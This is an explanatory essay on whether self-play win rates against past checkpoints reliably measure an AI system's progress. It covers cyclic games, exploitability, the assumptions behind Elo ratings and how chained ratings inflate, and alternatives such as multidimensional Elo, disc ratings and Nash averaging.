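# Whether self-play win rates against past versions reliably measure capability progress

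## What it means to beat a past version

Self-play trains an AI system at a competitive game by having it play against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and credits it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. A system that learns this way needs no human teacher, so its developers often have no obvious way to measure its ability. Many judge a new version by how often it beats earlier ones.

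AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a plain example of the method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) start with a neural network with random settings. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and choose the moves for both sides. The program scores each finished game as −1, 0 or +1. Training then moves the network's estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The adjusted network plays the next games, and this cycle repeats for 700,000 training steps.

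A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. It no longer learns, so developers can use it later as an opponent of fixed strength. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used matches against checkpoints to choose which network generated its training games. After each round of training, the new network played the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

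With enough checkpoints, developers can play each one against all the others and record the results in a table called a win-rate matrix. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) saved a simulated badminton player every 200,000 training steps up to six million, for 30 checkpoints, and ran 200 rallies for each cell of the matrix. At that sample size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a 54% score against the previous version is little evidence of improvement. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, and Ding interprets the exceptions as clashes of style, in which a player does well against recent opponents but remains vulnerable to an older one.

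Papers often publish only one row of the matrix. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the final version of a simulated boxer won more than 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint, over 1,000 games per pairing in each of three training runs. The paper presents this as a sign that training had not levelled off, which is the kind of inference in dispute.

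### Level scores

People also use "self-play win rate" for the result of a match between a system and an identical copy of itself. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and payoffs, the expected win rate is 50% however strong the player is, if a draw counts as half a win. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write the score of player v against player w as φ(v, w) and require that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). When a player faces itself, this becomes φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so the score must be zero, which is an even result.

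A match against a copy cannot show whether practice helped. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a language-model agent played 20 consecutive episodes against an identical instance of itself in each of two Minecraft team games. Its average points difference against the benchmark's built-in opponents then improved from −8 to −1.8 in one game (after 15 episodes) but fell from 3 to −5.2 in the other. The samples were small, with three repeats and one test episode per opponent in each.

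Two different players that learn at the same time can also stay level, because each one's gains cancel the other's. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen found that groups of species seem about as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one, and he suggested that this is because their competitors keep adapting too. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, quotes Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who argue that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators were at catching Eocene prey, but might still slaughter the Eocene prey if they met it. Similarly, the win rate between two self-play learners can stay flat while both improve, and playing one of them against a frozen checkpoint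 of the other can reveal the improvement.

A win rate can also stay flat while the agents get worse. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two separate networks against each other at a game of painting tiles on a grid, and the win rate between them stayed near 50%. Against an opponent that moved at random, one of them won 73.5% of games after 8,000 episodes but only 21.6% after 12,000, because each network had increasingly adapted to its partner's habits. This decline comes from one training run in a small study by an independent researcher. When Singh replaced the partner with a random player in a fifth of the training episodes, the win rate against a random opponent averaged 77.1% over ten runs.

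### Cycles, best responses and equilibrium

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Players of a transitive game can be ranked, and anyone who beats the top player can beat everyone below. The moves in rock, paper, scissors can't be ranked because they form a cycle in which paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors.

Suppose that a self-play system learns this game by looking, each time, for whatever beats its latest version. It starts with rock, moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. With a tie counted as half a win, its win rates in per cent are:

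| Version | Against version 1 (rock) | Against version 2 (paper) | Against version 3 (scissors) | Average over all earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rock) | 50 | 0 | 100 | none |
| 2 (paper) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 (scissors) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 (rock) | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Each version beats its predecessor every time, but version 4 is the same as version 1. A developer who looked only at those matches would see three perfect scores and miss the lack of progress. Balduzzi and colleagues argue more generally that self-play relies on transitivity, and that where a game isn't transitive, a series of local improvements can add up to no overall improvement. They think few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, so the question for a real game is how transitive it is.

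Three more terms describe how good a player is without comparing it to its past versions. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. For example, paper is the best response to a player who always chooses rock.

Exploitability is the average amount that a best response wins against a player. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of only 0.25, because the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

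A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing alone. At equilibrium in this game, both players choose each option at random a third of the time, and exploitability is zero. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) states formally that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium and bounds the worst losses a player can suffer.

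The equilibrium player wins exactly half the points against rock, paper and scissors. On a chart of win rates, it would appear to have made no progress, even though it is the only version that nobody can exploit. Version 2 scored 100% against its predecessor but loses every round to scissors. Win rates are usually more informative in richer games such as chess, where weak versions of a program make outright mistakes that sound play will punish. Still, a player can have a high win rate against past versions without being hard to exploit, and the reverse is also possible.

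Exploitability would be the better measure if it were easy to compute. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues explain in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that finding an exact best response requires searching the whole tree of possible games, which is infeasible for large games. Researchers usually train an opponent to exploit the program instead. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), researchers froze a checkpoint of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and trained a second agent solely to exploit it. Against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, this agent earned about 1 unit per round, compared with the 2 units per round a player would earn by winning every round with a successful bid.

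### Three kinds of progress

Miconi argues that one version can be called better than another only relative to a set of opponents. If player A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats nobody except A, then Z wins head to head, but hardly anyone would call Z the better player. Comparing them requires choosing a group of reference opponents, measuring how each player does against that group, and deciding what counts as doing well, such as the best average score or the best worst-case result.

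Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents used to compare a new version with its ancestors. The new version makes local progress if it does better than its ancestors against current opponents, historical progress if it does better against all opponents met so far, and global progress if it does better against all possible opponents.

In the rock, paper, scissors run, the only current opponent is the latest version. Version 3 makes local progress because it scores 100% against version 2, while version 2 scores 50% against itself. Version 3 is a historical step back because it averages 50% against versions 1 and 2 together, while version 2 averages 75%. The run never makes global progress because every version averages 50% against all three possible choices.

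A full win-rate matrix would expose this particular failure, but only once the run has produced scissors. Before then, with only rock and paper, paper has beaten everything in the system's history, so its historical progress is flawless. Balduzzi and colleagues warn more generally that a player that looks dominated may always belong to a cycle we have seen only part of.

Early research on coevolution, which bred competing programs against each other before the term self-play became common, made two assumptions that Miconi calls fragile: that local progress implies historical progress, and that historical progress implies global progress. He cites experiments in which the second assumption failed. Researchers can't measure global progress directly because that would require results against opponents that do not exist yet. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) recommends estimating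 it by testing a system against opponents from independent training runs, which the system has had no chance to adapt to.

In these terms, a new version's win over the latest checkpoint is evidence of local progress, and a better record than its predecessors' against the whole archive is evidence of historical progress. Developers usually want to claim global progress, and how far the first two support that claim is disputed. It depends on how likely it is, in a given game and with a given training method, that strategies missing from the system's own past would overturn the result. It also depends on the criterion for global progress, because a version can raise its average against all opponents and still have a weakness that a best response would exploit.

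Even global progress at one game does not imply capability at anything else. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of its three games, so the chess instance's strength was no evidence of skill at Go, which it had never played. Self-play on practical tasks also has a different structure from self-play in games. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) examines a set-up in which a challenger poses software problems and a solver attempts them. The paper argues that self-play in games like Go and chess should reach superhuman strength, given enough computing power and a large enough model, but that progress stops in the software set-up because a sufficiently intelligent challenger has winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

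### Why developers use past versions anyway

Past versions are convenient opponents because the developer already has their saved checkpoints and can run them at any hour, for thousands of games, paying only for the computing time.

A past version can also be an opponent of about the right strength. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, argue that self-play provides a suitable challenge at every skill level because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. This is truer of recent versions than of a whole archive. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training time is wasted on past versions that are too weak or too strong to teach anything. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in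 this card game, agents trained against their current selves ended up with win rates roughly one to six percentage points higher than agents trained against saved checkpoints, whose mistakes they had already learned to exploit. Bansal and colleagues had found the opposite with simulated bodies that raced and wrestled. Training against random old versions was more stable, because against the newest opponent one side tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered.

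Those results concern training, but measurement has a similar problem. Once a new version beats an old one in every game, the score cannot reflect later improvements. Developers get around this by choosing archived opponents that still win sometimes.

The last reason applies to systems that have surpassed the best humans. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero could still play outside programs, the computer world champions Stockfish and Elmo. For Go, Silver and colleagues chose DeepMind's own AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days. AlphaZero won 60 of the 100 games, but how strong we judge it to be at Go from that result depends on how strong we judge the older program to have been.

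## What Elo ratings assume, and how they can rise without progress

A win-rate matrix for 30 versions covers 435 pairings, so developers usually reduce it to one number per version, the Elo rating. Arpad Elo introduced the system for chess players in the early 1960s, and people now use it for Go, sports, video games and language models. Silver and colleagues present AlphaZero's training as a curve of Elo rating against training steps. Such a curve can fairly summarize the matches behind it, but it can also rise by thousands of points without the system getting any better.

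### The formula and the model behind it

Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, A's expected score against B, with a draw counted as half a win, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Conversely, a score of p implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points. Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of winning, which every 400 points multiplies by ten.

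Ratings start at some arbitrary value and move after each game. A's new rating is

a + K × (S − p)

where S is the actual result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), p is the predicted score and K sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Elo's own choices for K were 16 and 32, according to Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. With K at 32, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 24 points, and a player who loses to such an opponent gives up only 8.

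The formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The model gives every player a fixed strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Writing each strength as 10^(rating/400) turns this into Elo's formula, and the update rule estimates the strengths one game at a time. The model assumes that strengths don't change and that a single number per player is enough to predict every pairing. Frozen checkpoints meet the first assumption better than any human player does, but they can violate the second.

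Even where both hold, rating gaps need careful interpretation. Near the ends of the scale, small differences in score imply large differences in rating. Scoring 98 out of 100 implies a lead of 676 Elo points, 99 implies 798, and a perfect score implies an infinite lead. Gaps in different games aren't comparable. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish by 28 wins to none with 72 draws, a gap of 100 Elo points, and beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, a gap of about 400. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale.

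### When one number per player is enough

Each win rate implies a gap between two ratings, and a set of ratings can reproduce all the win rates only if those gaps are consistent with each other. If A beats B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C 75% of the time, Elo's formula requires A to beat C 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). If A beats C at any other rate, no ratings can reproduce all three win rates. This is true even at 80%, where there is no cycle because A still usually beats C.

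Balduzzi and colleagues prove the general condition. Write p(A,B) for the chance that A beats B. Ratings that reproduce every win rate exist if and only if, for every three players,

log(p(A,B)/p(B,A)) + log(p(B,C)/p(C,B)) + log(p(C,A)/p(A,C)) = 0

Each term is the logarithm of the odds in one pairing, called the log-odds. The condition is that for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A must add up to zero, just as the climbs and descents on a round trip cancel out.

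When they don't cancel, the table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a transitive part, which comes from one rating per player, and a cyclic part, which sums to zero for every player. The recipe is short. Give each player the average of its log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting itself as zero. The differences between these averages are the transitive part, and whatever they leave unexplained is the cyclic part. As an example, take three versions where A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A and C are level. In Elo points:

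| Pairing | Win rate | Implied lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 191 | 64 | 127 |
| B against C | 75% | 191 | 64 | 127 |
| C against A | 50% | 0 | −127 | 127 |

The transitive part ranks A above B and B above C. In the cyclic part, each player has a 127-point edge over the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. That edge is twice the gap between A and B in the transitive part.

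Elo ratings capture roughly the transitive part and lose the rest. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. In this example, that puts A 60 points above B and B 60 points above C, so the predicted win rates are 58% for A against B, 58% for B against C and 67% for A against C. These predictions give the right total for A even though all three are wrong. Many different win-rate matrices produce the same ratings, so nobody can tell from a published Elo curve whether the versions formed a cycle.

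### Chained ratings

A common shortcut is to play each new version only against its predecessor and add up the gains. A 55% score corresponds to a gain of about 35 Elo points. A hundred such gains add up to about 3,500 points, which would make the last version the favorite over the first by roughly 500 million to one.

The matches in the chain don't test that figure. With a hundred matches and a hundred rating gaps to estimate, some set of ratings fits perfectly whatever the results were. The triangle condition can't fail, because no three versions have all played one another.

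Suppose three versions beat one another in a circle, each beating the one before it 75% of the time. A 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points, so a system that goes once around the circle gains about 570 points in chained rating and ends up where it started. After ten laps, its rating is over 5,700 points higher. A single match between the newest version and the first would expose the error. After one lap, the chained ratings imply that the newest version wins 96% of the time, but the two are the same player, so each would score 50%.

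For a long chain of versions, a match between the last version and one a moderate distance back is a more useful check than a match against the first, where a large improvement and an enormous one both produce a near-perfect score. If each version scores 55% against the one before it, Elo predicts a score of 88% against the version ten steps earlier, and a few hundred games are enough to check whether that is about right. The test has to be repeated at several distances, since a single distance could miss a cycle of a certain length.

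Luck inflates chained ratings too. AlphaGo Zero's developers set the pass mark at 55% of 400 games to avoid promoting a network on noise alone. A candidate exactly as strong as its predecessor wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It wins more than 220 about 2% of the time, or 2.6% if exactly 220 is enough to pass. But a training run includes many tests. If a developer ran 700 without any real progress, about 14 candidates would pass. Each would add at least 36 points to a rating chained from the test scores, for a total of more than 500.

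The errors don't cancel, because the developer discards the candidates that fail, so even very bad results never lower the rating. The chained rating also overstates real gains. A candidate with a true win rate of 53% is 21 points stronger than its opponent. It passes the test about one time in five, and when it does, the rating rises by at least 36 points.

Replaying the match after a candidate has passed removes this bias, because the new games had no part in the selection, but it does not address cycles. AlphaGo Zero's developers also tied their published scale to earlier AlphaGo matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because they thought the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, had inflated self-play ratings too.

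### AlphaGo and Zen

Elo mispredicted some match results during the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind published the results of matches between seven AlphaGo variants, which had different components, and several older Go programs. One variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on a policy network, which suggests promising moves. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) found that these two variants formed a cycle with Zen, a commercial program that had been among the strongest before AlphaGo.

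Balduzzi and colleagues then fitted Elo ratings to the seven variants and Zen, and compared the predictions with the actual results. The last column comes from an extended rating they propose.

| Pairing (score of the first) | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

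The Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Elo's formula always ranks players in a single order, which here put the policy version first, then the value version, then Zen. But no order could have given the right favourite in all three pairings.

The evidence for the cycle depends on Zen's 60% score against the value version. Tuyls and colleagues give counts of 63 to 133 games for other pairings in the same data. If the Zen match was about as long as the shorter of these, the margin of error was about 12 percentage points, and the two programs could have been evenly matched. The case against Elo is stronger than the case for a cycle. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, and the policy version never lost to Zen, so Elo's formula predicts that the value version should beat Zen almost always. It scored 40%, and luck can't plausibly explain a difference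 that large.

Tuyls and colleagues found no cycles among the AlphaGo variants alone. Strength rose steadily as DeepMind added components, and the cycle appeared only when the analysis included Zen. The variants were partial builds of one program rather than successive checkpoints of a self-play run, so this case provides little evidence about how often checkpoints cycle. But it shows that a family of related programs can seem free of cycles until they are compared with a program from outside the family.

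### Adding a second dimension

Multidimensional Elo repairs the predictions by storing part of the cyclic component alongside the rating. In its simplest form, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y. The rating gap between A and B, which Elo would use alone, gets an extra term:

r(A) − r(B) + x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B)

The ordinary logistic curve then converts this sum into a win probability. Swapping the players flips the sign of the extra term, so it helps one player exactly as much as it hurts the other.

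Treat x and y as coordinates that place each player on a flat map. The term then depends on each player's distance from the centre and the angle between them. Three players spaced evenly around a circle each have the same advantage over the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. If their ratings are equal and the circle is the right size, the formula reproduces the cycle of three versions in which each beats the next 75% of the time, whereas Elo would predict 50% for every pairing. More pairs of coordinates can represent more complicated cycles.

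For the eight Go programs, the model with one added pair of numbers per player predicted all three favourites correctly and cut the overall distance between predicted and actual win rates from 0.85 to 0.35. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted and compared the models on the same table of results, and a model with three numbers per player will nearly always fit better than a model with one. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that the larger model captured something real about these programs.

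The extra coordinates can't improve a chained rating, because a chain contains no information about cycles for them to fit. They also make it harder to tell whether a new version is better than its predecessor, which is what a developer usually wants to know. The two versions can differ in rating, in the extra coordinates, or in both, and a change in the coordinates is a change of style that helps against some opponents and hurts against others.

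### Wrong rankings without a cycle

Elo can also put players in the wrong order when no cycle exists. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes games with three players in which the first narrowly beats both others, while the second beats the third easily. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. The game is transitive and A is the strongest player, but B's total score over its two pairings is 1.40 and A's is 1.10. Because Elo ratings match total scores, B ends up about 77 points above A and is predicted to score 61% against A, when it actually scores 45%.

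A self-play archive could easily contain an early, weak checkpoint C, a later checkpoint A that plays cautiously, and a newer checkpoint B that has learned to punish C's mistakes. B is rated higher than A because it beats C more often, even though it loses to A. Bertrand and colleagues treat this as a failure of Elo, although B does have the better average result. A developer who uses the ratings to predict a match between A and B will pick the wrong winner.

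Bertrand and colleagues propose disc ratings, which give each player a strength u and a consistency v. The log-odds that A beats B are then

v(A) × v(B) × (u(A) − u(B))

When all consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. A highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's games are all closer to coin flips. In the example above, disc ratings can reproduce all three win rates exactly by giving A the highest strength and a very low consistency. If some consistencies are negative, the same formula can represent a cycle.

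To test the method, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in win-rate matrices from a range of games and measured how well each system predicted them. On average across the games, disc ratings predicted the hidden results better than multidimensional Elo did, and used fewer numbers per player. They improved on plain Elo most in games known for cycles, such as Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among several battlefields.

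Disc ratings have the same weakness in a milder form. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, construct transitive games in which disc ratings and multidimensional Elo also get the order wrong, and one in which the disc method finds only cycles. They argue that all these methods fail because they try to fit the size of each win, while the order depends only on who beats whom. They therefore squash the win rates before fitting, so that scores of 55% and 95% count almost equally as wins, and prove that Elo then preserves the order of any transitive game without ties. In the example, A now has two wins, B one and C none.

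The proof assumes the true win rates are known. A developer can only estimate them from a sample of games, and the squashing magnifies sampling error when players are closely matched, as neighbouring checkpoints tend to be. For example, if a player's true win rate is 49% but it scores 51% in the sample, the weaker player would get a full win.

### Ratings that depend on the schedule

Playing more games of the same kind doesn't fix these problems, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. As long as the schedule connects all the players, directly or through others, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. But if, for some players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C don't add up to the log-odds of A beating C, that set depends on how often each pair meets. Two developers with the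 same players and unlimited games can therefore get different ratings if they arrange different matches.

The proof uses schedules without loops, in which only one route connects any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the log-odds along that route, as in a chained rating. If two routes between the same players give different sums, two schedules give different ratings. In the circle of three versions, the choice of schedule can put any version first. With only the matches 1–2 and 2–3, version 3 is rated highest, 382 points above version 1. With only 2–3 and 3–1, version 1 is rated highest, 382 points above version 2. With only 3–1 and 1–2, version 2 is rated highest. If all three pairs meet equally often, the ratings are equal.

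The schedule can reverse a ranking even when one player is plainly better. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players. Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of those games, as player 2 would. Player 2 plays only player 1, who is much stronger, and player 4, whom it beats 70% of the time. Players 4 and 5 are nearly level when they meet, so scoring 99% against player 5 earns a much higher rating than scoring 70% against player 4. Player 3 ends up about 640 points above player 2, which gives it a predicted win rate of 98% against a player it would usually lose to.

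More data makes the error look more certain. In a simulation of 10,000 games, Tang and colleagues computed 90% confidence intervals for the ratings by resampling the results, as operators of language-model leaderboards do. The intervals for players 2 and 3 were narrow and far apart. These intervals reflect luck in the games played, but not the effect of games that nobody scheduled.

In self-play, the developer sets the schedule of matches, often without thinking of it as a choice. Playing each checkpoint only against recent ones saves computing time and produces a schedule close to a chain. Choosing which past versions to keep has a similar effect. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding many copies of a player to the pool raises the ratings of the players that beat it.

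### How well Elo predicts real games

Tang and colleagues also provide the best defence of Elo. They first tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight collections of real results: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. For most collections, they fitted ratings to half the games and checked whether those ratings improved the predictions of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the other half. If the model were correct, the extra ratings would add nothing. The test rejected the model on all eight. But with up to 13 million games in a collection, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, so rejection alone doesn't show how badly Elo predicts.

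They then measured that directly by having several systems predict each game from the ones before it. The predictions are scored by log loss, where lower is better and always giving each player a 50% chance scores 0.693. TrueSkill is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The disc system here gives each player four pairs of numbers, and the pairwise system uses only past results between the two players.

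| Data | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Disc (four pairs) | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | not reported |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | not reported |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
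| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo or TrueSkill predicted best in the first six, even though the model behind Elo was wrong in every case. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a system's loss into two parts. One is the error that would remain if the system had the best possible settings from the start. The other, which they call regret, is the extra error from having to learn those settings from the games. A richer model lowers the remaining error but raises the regret. Elo has only one number per player to learn, and they prove that its average regret shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the number of players divided by the number of games, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. When each player has a few dozen games, learning quickly matters more for prediction than having a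 perfect model.

With many games per player, the disc and pairwise systems tend to do better than Elo. Both did on Hearthstone, where Elo was barely better than guessing. The disc system also did better than Elo on games simulated from a win-rate matrix of 888 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Tang and colleagues put the boundary at very roughly 1,000 games per player. Chatbot Arena is an exception. It has plenty of data, but the systems performed almost equally well, which suggests that one number per model describes those votes about as well as several do.

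A self-play archive is usually on the dense side of that boundary, because checkpoints can play as many games as the developer will pay for. Ding's badminton archive has 200 rallies for each pairing of its 30 checkpoints, or about 2,900 rallies per checkpoint by the same count. The main reason to prefer Elo for human players is that their results are scarce, which isn't the case there.

A rating system can also predict the next game well without reliably measuring progress. In most of these collections, players tend to meet opponents of similar strength, so a system scores well if it estimates small gaps accurately. But a claim that the newest version is 3,500 points better than the first relies on the sum of a hundred small gaps, and errors that hardly affect any single prediction can accumulate.

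Tang and colleagues prove that if everyone is equally likely to play everyone, Elo ranks players by their average win rates, given enough games. That order is correct whenever a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent in the pool. A full round robin between checkpoints therefore removes distortions caused by the schedule, but it still ranks them by average win rate, which is only as informative as the pool of opponents.

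## Nash averaging and other ratings that allow for cycles

The ranking from a full round robin depends on which players are in the pool and how many of each kind. In the 2018 paper that introduced multidimensional Elo, Balduzzi and colleagues also propose Nash averaging, which uses the same round robin but weights opponents unequally, based on the results. An opponent counts only if it belongs to a mixture of players that no player in the pool can beat on average.

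### How Nash averaging works

The first step converts each win rate to log-odds, using natural logarithms. An even pairing gives 0, a 99% win rate gives 4.6, and a log-odds of 2.3 equals a 400-point Elo difference. A developer has to cap perfect scores beforehand because their log-odds are infinite.

The second step treats the matrix of log-odds as a two-player game. Each player chooses a team, which is a probability distribution over the agents, and draws one agent from it. A player's payoff is the log-odds that their agent beats the other player's. At a Nash equilibrium, both players choose a team that no other team beats on average. If one agent has better than even odds against all the others, the team consists of that agent alone. In an evenly balanced cycle of three agents, the team gives each a probability of one third.

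Several teams can be unbeatable at once. For example, if two identical agents share the top place, any split of the probability between them is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues use the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly, and prove that there is only one.

Each agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its expected log-odds of beating an opponent drawn from this team. No agent beats the team on average, so no rating is above zero, and every agent on the team scores zero. In a purely transitive pool with a single best agent, each agent's rating is the negative of its distance from that best agent.

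An agent with a rating of zero can still be easy to beat. If three agents form a cycle in which each beats the next 99% of the time, all three have a Nash average of zero, even though each loses to one of the others almost every time. Only a player that picks one of the three at random for each game, with equal probability, avoids losing more than half its games to any agent in the pool.

This also means the newest version on a progress chart can't rate above zero, however strong it is. If it beats all its predecessors, its rating is zero and theirs fall, so a developer has to recalculate the whole chart after adding each version.

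### Copies in the pool

In that cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6. Balduzzi and colleagues add a second copy of C to show what happens when a pool contains duplicates.

| Agent | Plain average, one C | Plain average, two Cs | Nash average, either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| C (each copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copy of C adds an opponent that loses to B and beats A. The plain average now puts B 2.3 above A, or 400 Elo points, even though A still beats B 99% of the time. Fitted Elo ratings also put B ahead, by about 180 points. The equilibrium avoids this error by splitting C's third of the weight between the two copies, and Balduzzi and colleagues prove that exact copies never affect Nash averages.

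Self-play archives contain many near-copies because developers usually save checkpoints on a schedule, whether or not the system's play has changed. Suppose a run passes quickly through A and B, then stays at C for ten checkpoints. The plain average would put B about 1,200 Elo points ahead of A. That gap depends on how long the run stayed at C and how often the developer saved checkpoints, neither of which affects whether B is better than A.

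Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings in transitive pools too. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts A will beat C only 63% of the time.

Neighbouring checkpoints are rarely exact copies, and small differences between them can change their equilibrium weights much more than their ratings. Suppose that one copy of C beats the other 51% of the time and they are otherwise identical. The weaker copy's weight then falls from a sixth to zero, but its Nash average falls by only about 2 Elo points. A developer therefore shouldn't read a checkpoint's weight as a measure of its strength.

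### How a narrow result can move the ratings

The ratings themselves can also jump. In a second example, Balduzzi and colleagues start with a cycle of three agents in which each has log-odds of 1 over the next, a win rate of 73%. They add a transitive part that favours agent 1 over agent 2 and agent 2 over agent 3, and increase its weight ε. The log-odds become:

- 1 + ε for agent 1 against agent 2
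- 1 + ε for agent 2 against agent 3
- 1 − 2ε for agent 3 against agent 1

While ε is below one half, agent 3 still beats agent 1, so the cycle remains. The equilibrium weights are (1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3 and (1 + ε)/3, and all three Nash averages are zero. Once ε passes one half, agent 1 beats both others and gets all the weight. Agent 2's Nash average drops immediately from 0 to about −1.5, a drop of about 260 Elo points.

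The matrix barely changes at that moment. Agent 1 had been narrowly losing to agent 3 and now narrowly beats it, and agent 2 doesn't play in that match.

To see what this would do to a progress chart, let agent 3 be the oldest checkpoint, agent 2 the middle one and agent 1 the newest. The newest beats the middle one 82% of the time, the middle one beats the oldest 82% of the time, and the newest and oldest are about level. The ratings in Elo points depend on how the newest scores against the oldest:

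| Checkpoint | Plain average, newest scores 49% | Plain average, newest scores 51% | Nash average, newest scores 49% | Nash average, newest scores 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | −85 | −89 | 0 | −7 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | −261 |
| Newest | 85 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash chart is flat if the score is 49%, but shows a collapse followed by a recovery if it is 51%. With 200 games per pairing, as in Ding's badminton archive, luck would largely decide which chart the developer sees. The plain averages are stable, but they show steady progress of at least 170 points between two checkpoints that are about equal. Nash averaging gets that comparison roughly right in both cases, but its rating of the checkpoint in between is unstable.

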